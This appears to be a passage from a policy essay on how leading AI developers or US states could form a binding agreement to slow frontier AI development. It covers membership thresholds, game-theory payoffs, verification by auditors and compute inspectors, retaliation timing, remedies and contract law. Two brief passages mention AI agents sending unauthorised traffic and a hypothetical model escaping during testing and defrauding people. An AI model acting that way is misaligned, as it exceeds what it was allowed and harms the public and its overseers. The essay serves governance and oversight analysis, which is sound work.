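Even if AI developers were allowed to make an agreement, they would have to decide which of them must sign before any of them slows down. Illinois's compact needed 38 states to take effect, and Maryland's versions needed two or six. A threshold of five developers would cover most of the leading ones in the United States, but the list of leading developers could be out of date within a year.

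### Why five members are better than four

Suppose five developers are considering a slowdown. Each one that restrains itself pays 3 in lost business and gives every developer, itself included, a benefit of 1, because a disaster becomes less likely. If *k* developers restrain themselves, each of them nets *k* − 3 and each of the others gets *k*:

| Developers showing restraint | Each of them nets | Each of the others gets |
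|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | – |

All five would be better off with 2 each than with nothing. But without an agreement, a developer that drops out saves 3 and loses only 1, whatever the others do.

If an agreement takes effect with four members, each member nets 1 and the outsider gets 4. The outsider won't join, because its payoff would fall to 2, and no member will leave, because the agreement would then lapse and the member would get 0. The agreement is therefore stable once it exists, but every developer would rather be the outsider, so each of the five may wait for the other four to sign.

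A threshold of five prevents free riding, because the agreement takes effect only if all five developers sign. A developer that refuses gets 0, since nobody then shows restraint, and one that completes the agreement gets 2. The drawback is that any developer can block the agreement. The other four stand to gain 8 in total, so the last to sign could demand money, computing power or softer rules in return for signing.

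Giving every party a veto is less risky with five parties than with 38. If each developer independently has a 90 per cent chance of signing, the chance that all five sign is 59 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the 37 states Illinois would have waited for. The chance that at least four developers sign is 92 per cent. But each developer would be less likely to sign if only four were needed, because each could hope to be the one left out.

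Maryland's two-state compact could work with so few members because their losses would offset each other and no other state would gain seats. But when two AI developers hold back their products, their customers can go to the other three. In the table, each of the two loses 1.

The Mid-Atlantic bill, which involved Maryland and five other states, is closer to the size an AI agreement would need. Critics complained in the Baltimore Sun that nobody seemed to have spoken to legislative leaders in the other five states. AI developers are further along than Maryland's legislators were, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together for several weeks by mid-September 2026.

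*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) adds that having few developers makes it easier to find partners and notice violations, but each deal still takes a lot of work to arrange and verify. Five developers form ten pairs, so one joint agreement should take less work than a separate agreement for each pair.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI) are already a plausible group for such an agreement. All five signed the White House accord in September, as did Nvidia, which mainly sells chips. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) argues that this would help less than it sounds, because the accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

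Gan's economic model has three developers, each deciding how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that automates the engineering work in AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the developers compete, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of a catastrophe is 75 per cent. A common rule that sets the pace extends the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to about 4 per cent. If the developers keep racing but each must use a quarter of its computing power for safety, the chance is still about 54 per cent.

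The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls the calibration illustrative. The comparison between one developer and all of them is more useful than the exact figures. When one developer adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, so most of the benefit depends on binding every developer.

### The list of developers can change

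The Illinois drafters could use the census to determine which states had to join, and the list of states rarely changes. AI companies can merge, go bankrupt or move abroad, and new ones are more common. An agreement that named five AI companies could become impossible to complete if two of them merged before signing.

The Illinois General Assembly's bill set a size test instead of naming states, and an AI agreement could set one instead of naming developers. California and New York apply their AI safety laws to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws.

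Outsiders would find that test hard to apply. CSIS relies on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 showed only three models above the threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. A list of leading developers that omits Anthropic and Google is plainly incomplete, probably because companies seldom publish how much computing power they used. An agreement would therefore have to require them to disclose it.

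A test based on size can also miss a cheap but capable model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent only $6 million on R1, released in January 2025, though CSIS notes that the full cost, including hundreds of experiments, seems to have been much higher. A bill in Michigan would cover a developer that spent more than $5 million on a model and more than $100 million on all its models within a year. The European Union lets its AI Office add models that fall below the usual threshold. An agreement could give an independent body the same power, which would suit a changing industry better than a fixed threshold.

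CSIS finds that only a handful of companies have the computing power, expertise and funds to keep advancing the frontier. But an outsider can spoil a slowdown just by catching up with the companies that have agreed to wait.

Suppose the best developer outside an agreement is six months behind the members and keeps working at the members' old speed. If the members halve their speed, it catches up in a year. If they stop completely, it catches up in six months. Chinese developers are months rather than years behind the American leaders. An agreement among American companies could therefore give its members some time for safety work, but a long one would probably need Chinese members or a separate understanding with China.

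Open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, create a problem that has no equivalent in redistricting. A state that leaves a compact can rejoin and restore a fair map, but a developer cannot recall weights that people have already copied. A newcomer could use those weights to build a dangerously capable model without spending enough to count as a frontier developer. Members would therefore have to agree on when to publish weights as well as when to train models.

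In theory, more openness could also slow the race. Gan finds that if every developer immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, because nobody could get ahead and each would face the full danger that its own research added. As Gan acknowledges, real releases come late, leave some research private and help foreign rivals, so one company publishing its weights would not have this effect.

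Members could instead pool their work. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a single global project that would replace competing companies and could divide its resources between safety and development as its members saw fit. The paper warns that this might require unprecedented coordination between states, and that the project could become powerful relative to any one of them. The project would end the rivalry among its members, but it could still face competition from a newcomer outside it.

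### Whether a newcomer should suspend the agreement

Under Illinois's bill, if a non-member state grew enough to gain a third district, the compact was suspended until that state joined. States could gain districts only once a decade, after the census, and only a few small states were likely to reach three.

A new AI company can reach the frontier at any time. If the chance of this were 30 per cent each year, an agreement with the same clause would have about a one-in-three chance of lasting three years without a suspension. Every newcomer would gain a veto over an agreement it had never joined. A member that regretted signing could also fund a newcomer to escape its duties.

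Suspension would also hurt the members it was meant to protect. In the five-developer example, if a sixth developer appears and keeps racing, the five members still net 2 each while the newcomer gets 5. The members may resent that, but they would each get 0 if they suspended the agreement.

The answer changes if the newcomer takes the members' customers. Suppose each newcomer reduces every member's net gain from the agreement by 1. That gain would fall to 1 after the first newcomer and 0 after the second, and a third would leave members worse off than with no agreement. It is therefore reasonable to release members from the agreement at some point, but not as soon as a competitor arrives.

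A better clause would keep the agreement in force for, say, six months while the newcomer decided whether to join on the same terms. After that, members could suspend it only if an independent tester found that the newcomer's models matched theirs. Felstead describes a contract, proposed by Alaga and Schuett, under which developers pay a third party to test their models for dangerous abilities, tell each other when a model fails, and pause certain work. The same tester could assess a newcomer's models if the newcomer agreed to cooperate or the models were on sale.

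The offer to form the agreement would need a short deadline too. The Maryland General Assembly left its six-state offer open until the end of 2032, more than 15 years after the vote. If an offer to AI developers stayed open that long, the agreement could come to depend on the signature of a company that no longer mattered.

### What the leader and its followers give up

States in a redistricting compact can count the seats they exchange, but AI developers have no comparable unit for measuring their concessions. Depending on how the agreement works, a three-month delay might erase the leading company's lead or take away a follower's chance to overtake.

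A freeze stops every developer where it is. That favours the leader, as a model of two countries in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) illustrates. Winning the race is worth 1. A frontrunner whose rival has paused will pause too if

*C* ≥ *W* ÷ (1 − *s*) × (1 − e<sup>−*B*</sup>) × *L* − 1

Here *C* is the harm from a disaster, *W* is the loss from coming second, and *s* is the chance that racing ends safely. *B* is how much a country's odds of winning improve if it alone races, and *L* is its chance of losing if both countries behave the same way.

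The same reasoning applies to a follower, using its own chance of losing. Suppose coming second is worth nothing (*W* = 1), racing has a 20 per cent chance of disaster, and racing alone doubles a competitor's odds of winning. A leader with a 70 per cent chance of winning accepts the freeze if *C* is at least −0.25, which holds even if a disaster would be no worse for it than coming second. For a follower with a 30 per cent chance, *C* must be at least 0.75, so it accepts only if it thinks a disaster would be much worse than coming second.

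A ceiling on abilities has the opposite effect. Every developer may advance to an agreed level and must then wait for safety work to catch up. The leader reaches the ceiling first and waits while its rivals close the gap.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that a leading company might pause even without an agreement. In their two-company model, a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. In the equilibrium they call pacing, the follower races to catch up. The leader may advance somewhat beyond what safety work can support, but then pauses until either safety work or the follower catches up. If the risk of disaster is low, the companies race instead. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, and an agreement might help most there by settling which one the companies expect.

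Critics have questioned Anthropic's sincerity, and one way to judge a leader's sincerity is by which of these two kinds of slowdown it proposes. A leader that proposes a freeze may be protecting its position, whereas one that proposes a ceiling is offering to give up its lead. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days falls between them. Each developer would wait when it had a much stronger model, so the leader would be delayed first but might end up about as far ahead as before.

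The leader could also compensate followers for accepting a freeze, perhaps with computing power or safety research. But compensating a competitor for slowing down would make the antitrust problem worse.

### Rewards for joining

A government could avoid much of the difficulty with thresholds by rewarding developers for joining. In the five-developer example, dropping out is worth 2 to each developer. A reward of more than 2 for each member would make joining the better choice whatever the others did, so no developer would need to wait for the others or be able to veto the agreement.

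*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes rewarding developers who take part with protection from some lawsuits. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards, and developers could choose to have one of these bodies audit them every year. A certified developer could not be sued under tort law, which covers injuries and damage to property, over someone else's misuse of its models. It would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body withdrew its certificate.

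Ball wants several bodies to compete, partly to keep costs down. But competition could lead developers to pick the most lenient body. The commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, but only if it noticed the problem in time.

The reward would probably attract the companies that are already easiest to regulate. Ball observes that victims tend to sue whichever company has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese startup and built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used Manus in a way that harmed someone, Anthropic would be by far the easiest target. Protection from such lawsuits is therefore valuable to Anthropic, but much less valuable to a Chinese developer that American courts can hardly reach.

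American developers of open-weight models might want the protection even more. Users can remove the safeguards from these models, so Ball thinks liability law would in effect hold the developers responsible however careful they had been. For the same reason, it is hard to say what standard they could meet. Ball suggests they could have separate standards, which would bring them into the scheme but might also give them easier terms than their rivals.

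The protection may also be worth too little to justify a long delay. If a developer faces a 5 per cent chance each year of losing a $10 billion lawsuit over misuse, protection is worth about $500 million a year. That would pay for a great deal of testing, but it would not persuade the company to hold back a model for two months if the delay cost $2 billion in sales.

Ball would leave developers liable for their own accidents, such as a model that escapes during testing and defrauds people, so they would still have a strong reason to prevent them. For misuse, however, the audits would replace the threat of lawsuits, so the audits would have to make developers at least as careful as that threat would.

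### States as the parties

States could make the agreement instead of the companies. Each would pass the same AI safety law, which would take effect once enough other states had passed it, much as Massachusetts and Connecticut did with their banking laws. Developers would have to comply whether or not they liked the terms, as with a federal law.

California, New York and Illinois already require the developers their laws cover to publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, CSIS reports. These laws govern safety procedures, not the pace of AI development. Illinois also requires outside evaluations. Legislators in New York and California removed similar requirements from their bills, in New York's case after fierce opposition. California might address the fear that either state would be burdening its technology companies alone by passing a conditional law, under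 which the Illinois rule would take effect only if New York adopted it too.

States need each other less for AI than for redistricting, though. When Maryland debated its six-state bill, the Republican leader in the Senate, J.B. Jennings, objected to depending on other states' maps, WYPR reported. "Why do we care what another state does with theirs?" he asked. A state has an obvious reason to care about a dangerous AI system built elsewhere. But while Maryland could never draw Virginia's map, a state can act alone on AI by regulating any company that sells within its borders.

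Partner states would still add bargaining power. A developer might give up customers in one state to avoid a strict law, but California, New York and Illinois together have a little over a fifth of the population, based on their 95 of the 435 House seats. A threshold based on members' share of the population, similar to the popular-vote compact's count of electors, would measure that power better than a list of states. It would also prevent any one state from blocking the agreement.

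The sponsors of these three laws already work together. In the September letter, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), five of them asked developers to negotiate a pacing framework. They did not propose matching limits in their own states, although they may be the legislators best placed to write them.

Such limits would face two constitutional obstacles. The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have long held that it also restricts states when Congress has not acted. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from farms that keep breeding pigs in very small pens, even though out-of-state farmers bore most of the cost. That ruling should help a state that sets safety rules for AI sold to its residents, as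 long as they treat local and outside companies alike.

California's power to regulate products sold in the state helps much less with a model that a company trains in Texas and uses only for its own research. The company sells nothing in California that contains the model, so California would be regulating conduct in another state. Yet many people who call for a slowdown are most concerned about AI that speeds up AI research. States could also face legal challenges if they favoured developers from other member states. The New England banking laws did something similar, but a federal statute allowed it, and there is no such statute for AI.

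The other obstacle is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. That December, President Trump ordered that a task force be set up to challenge such laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override the ones it considers burdensome. A single act of Congress could override every member's law, though an executive order cannot repeal any of them.

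Joining a compact would not protect the states from federal preemption unless Congress had consented to the compact. Matching state laws might make Congress less inclined to preempt them, since one of the main arguments for preemption is that companies cannot cope with different rules in every state.

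## How a breach would be detected and answered

An agreement among states or companies deters cheating only if the other members can detect a breach and respond to it. Sponsors of the redistricting compacts could mostly assume that members would be able to do both. District maps are public, and the Illinois General Assembly's bill required each commission to publish its plan at least seven days before certifying it. A state whose partner cheated could redraw its own map, though not always quickly. Maryland's response to the new maps in Texas and Florida could not affect the 2026 election, according to Democracy Docket's *Maryland Democrats clear first hurdle on path to redistricting*.

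AI developers are worse placed than states to detect a breach and to answer one. Much of what a slowdown would restrict happens out of sight, and a developer that retaliates by racing may endanger people outside the agreement. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026).

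### What rivals can see

| What the agreement covers | What rivals can see unaided | What else they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety policies | The full text | Nothing |
| Release dates | The release itself | Nothing |
| Testing before release | The developer's own summary | An outside evaluator with access to the model and the results |
| Computing power used in training | Rough estimates, if any | Usage reports that inspectors can check |
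| Internal use of unreleased models | Almost nothing | Permanent access to the company's systems and staff |

The terms that are easiest to check do the least to slow AI development. If a developer releases a model before an agreed date, everyone knows the same day. But a limit on releases would still let the developer use the model internally to build the next one.

Outsiders can only partly check test results. A developer can publish a summary, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely shows whether a company toned down or withheld bad results.

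### Evaluators, inspectors and records of computing power

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance that an outside audit could provide. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and they consider this the best of current practice. The second level, their near-term goal for the leading developers, covers the whole company and gives auditors greater access to confidential information. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026.

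A developer that is losing sales by keeping its side of an agreement has more reason to demand that much certainty than a customer choosing a chatbot, who may not need it.

The same proposal would have auditors examine a company's internal use of models, allocation of computing power, and records of decisions. It warns that findings can become misleading within days or weeks, so auditors would need to combine periodic reviews with continuous automated monitoring. An annual audit might find a breach long after the company had benefited from it.

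The evaluators also have to be independent. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a team of supervisors inside each developer and paying them from a fund to which all the developers contribute. The team could halt certain actions, such as starting a training run above an agreed size. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea, but the shared fund would prevent a company from silencing its supervisors by refusing to pay them.

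Access does not guarantee quick detection, though. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. If a company can take two months to understand what its own systems are doing, an outside evaluator may need at least as long.

Inspectors checking computing power have to confirm that known data centres are doing what their owners report and that there are no undeclared ones, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes six methods. Three use hardware: security features built into AI chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

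Baker and colleagues think each method could eventually verify compliance on its own. The methods that depend on people could start soonest, though nobody knows how well they would work. The hardware still needs substantial research. All of the methods are meant for agreements between countries, and companies have no intelligence agencies. But American developers may be easier to check in other ways, because they operate under many of the same laws and their employees often move between them.

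Even perfect records of computing power would not show how fast AI was improving, since a better training method can produce a stronger model from the same chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore considers a system in which states ban training above a set amount of computing power and restrict research that would undermine the ban. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with such research limits, including search warrants and reviews of training code, and warns that some are not ready to use. Developers cannot obtain search warrants against each other, but they could agree by contract to let a neutral inspector read their training code.

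### How quickly the others must respond

The payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma can show how much time the other members have to detect and answer a breach. Each quarter, a developer gets 3 if everyone shows restraint, 5 if it alone cheats, and 2 once everyone is racing. Let *d* be the value today of receiving 1 next quarter. It is less than 1 because developers prefer earlier profits and the contest may end before the next quarter.

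Suppose the others respond to a breach after *k* quarters and never return to restraint. Permanent restraint is worth 3 ÷ (1 − *d*) in total. Cheating is worth

[5 × (1 − *d*<sup>*k*</sup>) + 2 × *d*<sup>*k*</sup>] ÷ (1 − *d*)

The 5 applies until the others respond and the 2 applies from then on. Restraint is at least as good as cheating if 3 ≥ 5 − 3*d*<sup>*k*</sup>, which means that

*d*<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 2) = 2/3

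If *d* is 0.9, the response must come within three quarters:

| Quarters before the response | *d*<sup>*k*</sup> | Value of cheating | Value of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 23.0 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 25.7 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 28.1 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 30.3 | 30 |

Nine months might be enough time to detect and answer a breach. If an evaluator takes two months to recognise the breach, arbitrators take two more to confirm it, and the other developers need three to restart their training, the response comes after seven months. The Waterfront Commission dispute took more than five years from New Jersey's withdrawal law to the final ruling, and a process that slow would be useless here.

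The deadline depends heavily on *d*. If *d* is 0.95, the others have seven quarters to respond, and if it is 0.8, they have one. At 0.6, even one quarter is too long. A developer that sees a 40 per cent chance each quarter of the race being decided for good has a *d* of 0.6 at most, so the threat of later retaliation would not deter it. In Gan's model of three racing developers, the whole period lasts 18 months, so a response after nine months would come halfway through.

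Evaluators may also miss a breach. If they catch it with probability *q*, the condition becomes *q* × *d*<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ 2/3. With *d* at 0.9 and a response after two quarters, they would have to catch at least 82 per cent of breaches.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) gets a much lower figure from a model of two countries that agree to pause. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2 and a race 1. A 32 per cent chance of detection in time is enough to deter cheating, because a cheater has little to gain and a lot to lose. Gan chose these values for illustration, so the difference between 32 and 82 per cent mainly shows how much the required chance of detection depends on the temptation to cheat.

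Faster detection can also delay a halt. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can each permanently stop developing AI. If neither can quickly see that the other has stopped, both may race until a disaster occurs. But when each firm is somewhat unsure whether its rival would ever stop, better monitoring can tempt both to wait for the other to go first. An agreement that takes effect for both firms on the same date should reduce this temptation.

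### If cheating brings a lasting lead

The calculation assumes that retaliation reduces the cheater's payoff to 2. A state that gerrymanders can lose its party's advantage at the next election if its partner redraws too. But a developer that cheats may have used the time before retaliation to build a better model, which then helps it build the next one.

Let *x* be the cheater's quarterly payoff after the others respond. The condition is now *d*<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ 2 ÷ (5 − *x*). If *x* is 2.5 and *d* is 0.9, the deadline shortens from three quarters to two. If the lead raises *x* to 3, any delay is too long, because the cheater does at least as well in the race as it did under the agreement.

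*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, also examines lasting leads. In one version of its model, rivals see a new AI model only when its developer deploys it, so a cheater can race in secret until then. If the agreed pace is half of full speed and deployment takes six months, the cheater gains a lead equal to three months' work at full speed. Restraint fails at any delay when the risk of disaster is low, but can survive any delay when the risk is high enough that racing would be too dangerous even for the cheater. At some risks in between, restraint lasts only if the delay is short. The paper suggests placing evaluators inside each company to shorten the delay.

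The longer a pause lasts, the less time there is to detect a breach. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan starts with one country six months ahead of the other. Both stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, and their total computing power doubles every six months. If the follower cheats at the start, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, 5.7. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a breach would work at first but fail a year later, even though the visible gap between the countries had not changed.

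Monitoring must therefore become more intensive and more expensive as the pause continues. In Gan's main example, both countries are willing to pay for it only until about month 19. If they have equal computing power from the start, the follower could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could not begin without cheaper monitoring. Leading American developers probably resemble this case more than the main example, because several are close rivals. A series of short pauses, each followed by a decision on whether to continue, would suit them better than one long pause.

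### If retaliation endangers everyone else

A state that retaliates with a gerrymander deprives voters of fair districts until someone redraws the map, but AI developers that retaliate by dropping their safeguards could permanently harm people who never signed the agreement.

A developer's threat to race if a rival cheats is believable mainly when other people bear the harm. Under the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a developer that keeps its promise after a rival has cheated gets 1, and racing would raise this to 2. If the extra danger reduces the developer's own payoff by 1.5, racing leaves it with only 0.5, so it will not retaliate and its rivals have no reason to fear that it will. If the danger reduces the developer's payoff by 0.1 and the public's by 10, the developer gains 0.9 by racing, so it will retaliate.

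Gan finds that, under the most dangerous assumptions of the two-country model, a threat to retaliate against cheating by joining the race is not credible at first. An immediate race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with about 2 per cent for a three-year joint pause, so a country whose rival cheated would rather keep waiting. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research has made racing less dangerous.

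A release clause for AI developers should therefore release them from fewer obligations than the Illinois clause did. After a breach, members could resume training at their own pace but would still have to test their models, protect them from theft and hold back those that failed. The cheater might keep an advantage by skipping these steps. If that left it with 2.5 instead of 2, the others would have two quarters to respond instead of three. Keeping the safeguards justifies losing that quarter, but the shorter response time increases the need for other penalties.

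### Remedies that do not restart the race

| Remedy | What the cheater loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | Compensation for losses that rivals can prove | Slow, and the losses are hard to prove |
| Posted bond | Money it deposited when it joined | The right amount is hard to set |
| Arbitration | Whatever the arbitrators order | Binds only those who agreed to it |
| Suspension | Benefits that members share | May make the cheater less safe |
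| Regulator's order | Permission to train or release a model | Requires a law and expert staff |

A bond may be the most useful of these penalties that developers could arrange themselves. Suppose that cheating for two quarters earns a developer $2 billion and that evaluators catch 80 per cent of breaches. The bond would have to exceed $2.5 billion to deter cheating, because at that amount the expected loss only equals the gain. Paying forfeited money into a fund for safety research, rather than to the other members, would avoid giving them a reason to accuse a rival falsely.

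Somebody has to decide whether a breach occurred. Under the Maryland General Assembly's 2018 version of the Potomac Compact, a state was released if its own attorney general found that a partner had broken the agreement. In an AI agreement, this would be like letting a company's own lawyers decide whether a competitor had broken it. Arbitrators would be more neutral, could include technical experts and could hear evidence about trade secrets in private. Many arbitration bodies also provide emergency arbitrators, who can issue temporary orders within weeks. But the agreement should require arbitrators to publish their findings, or the public might never learn that a developer had dropped its safeguards.

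Suspension has a precedent in American banking. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how, before the country had a central bank, the New York clearing house examined members when rumours spread about them and suspended or expelled those that did not pass. Expulsion hurt a bank because it needed the clearing house to settle payments with other banks.

AI developers have nothing comparable yet. Felstead's list of shared benefits includes accident reports, safety methods and computing power for safety work. Cutting off a careless developer from these would make it more dangerous, so suspension works better for benefits that are mainly commercial. Ball's proposed protection from lawsuits for certified developers would be suitable, because a developer that lost it for cheating could be sued but would still receive safety information.

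Suspension also carries some antitrust risk. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative for office-supply shops had expelled a member without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the expulsion was automatically illegal only if the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something that members needed to compete. A court would examine a suspension more closely the more it hurt the developer.

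A regulator could protect the public directly and act against developers that never signed, but its powers would depend on the law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) compares two proposals from June 2026. OpenAI's would require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block the model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation missed its deadline. Only Anthropic's would provide a remedy for a failed test, by letting the government stop or reverse a release.

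### What contract law adds, and what weakens it

A contract between companies is in some ways more binding than an interstate compact, which FairVote has described as "a binding contract between two states". A company cannot repeal a contract as a legislature can repeal a statute, and it lacks the immunity that defeated the Waterfront Commission's suit against New Jersey. If money would not repair the damage, a court can order a company to keep its promise. During a lawsuit, the other side can usually demand internal documents, which could show how the developer had used an unreleased model.

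All this depends on the agreement being lawful. Courts generally refuse to enforce a promise that violates antitrust law, so a developer could sign an unlawful limit on training, break it and then use its illegality as a defence.

Even if the agreement is lawful, the harm from a breach is hard to price. Contract damages normally compensate the other members for their losses, so those members would have to show how many customers they would have kept if the cheater had waited. Members can agree on a sum in advance, but American courts enforce it only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss and not a punishment. The same rule could make a very large bond unenforceable. Harm to the public does not count as a loss to the other members, so the agreed sum would probably be too small. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, however much damage a disaster causes.

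Companies can also change in ways that states do not. A developer remains bound if a new owner buys its shares, but the agreement usually does not transfer to a buyer that takes only its models and equipment. Members could promise to sell these assets only to buyers that join the agreement, and let an arbitrator block any sale that breaks the promise. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a developer facing a costly halt to its work could also withdraw, restructure or move the work to another country. They suggest that investors, insurers and cloud providers deal only with developers that accept supervision, which would limit what a company gained by leaving.

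A developer close to bankruptcy has the most reason to gamble on a risky model, and a claim for damages deters it least. If it files for bankruptcy in the United States, it can ask a court for permission to abandon a contract that both sides are still performing. The other members would then usually have to claim damages as unsecured creditors. A bank guarantee is safer, because the bank has to pay even if the developer cannot.

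Directors' duties to shareholders leave them room to sign such an agreement, because American courts give directors wide freedom to decide that a contract serves the company's long-term interests. Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Shareholder pressure is greater after signing. If breaking the agreement would earn a developer $5 billion and cost it $1 billion in damages, some shareholders will want it to break the agreement and pay. The penalty therefore has to exceed the profit from cheating, or a court has to be able to order the developer to stop.

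### Notice before leaving

An AI agreement could adapt the Illinois compact's limit on withdrawal in the six months before an election. Developers have no equivalent of a fixed election date, so the agreement would require six months' notice of withdrawal at any time.

A notice period would remove most of the advantage of leaving. A departing member that kept its promises during that period would continue to get 3 each quarter. When the period ended, everyone could start racing on the same day, so the departing member would get 2 rather than the 5 that comes from racing alone. Without a notice period or a fixed term, a member might be able to leave almost at once, because the rule that let New Jersey leave its compact came from ordinary contract law.

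The notice period should be at least as long as the other members need to restart training. In Gan's main example, a one-month delay in restarting shortens the time the agreement can last from about 19 months to 15, and a two-month delay shortens it to 11. But members would spend a long notice period preparing to race, for example by buying chips. The agreement should therefore keep its limits and inspections in force until the last day of the period, and require members to negotiate during it.

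The Illinois rule protected elections but left states free to withdraw while their maps were being drawn. An AI agreement with the same gap would let a developer give notice, begin a large training run under the agreement's rules and finish it after leaving. To close the gap, members could agree that any model they begin training before they leave must still pass its tests.

Members released by another member's breach should not have to give notice. If detection took two months, arbitration another two and the notice period six, they could not respond until ten months after the breach, one month past the deadline in the worked example.
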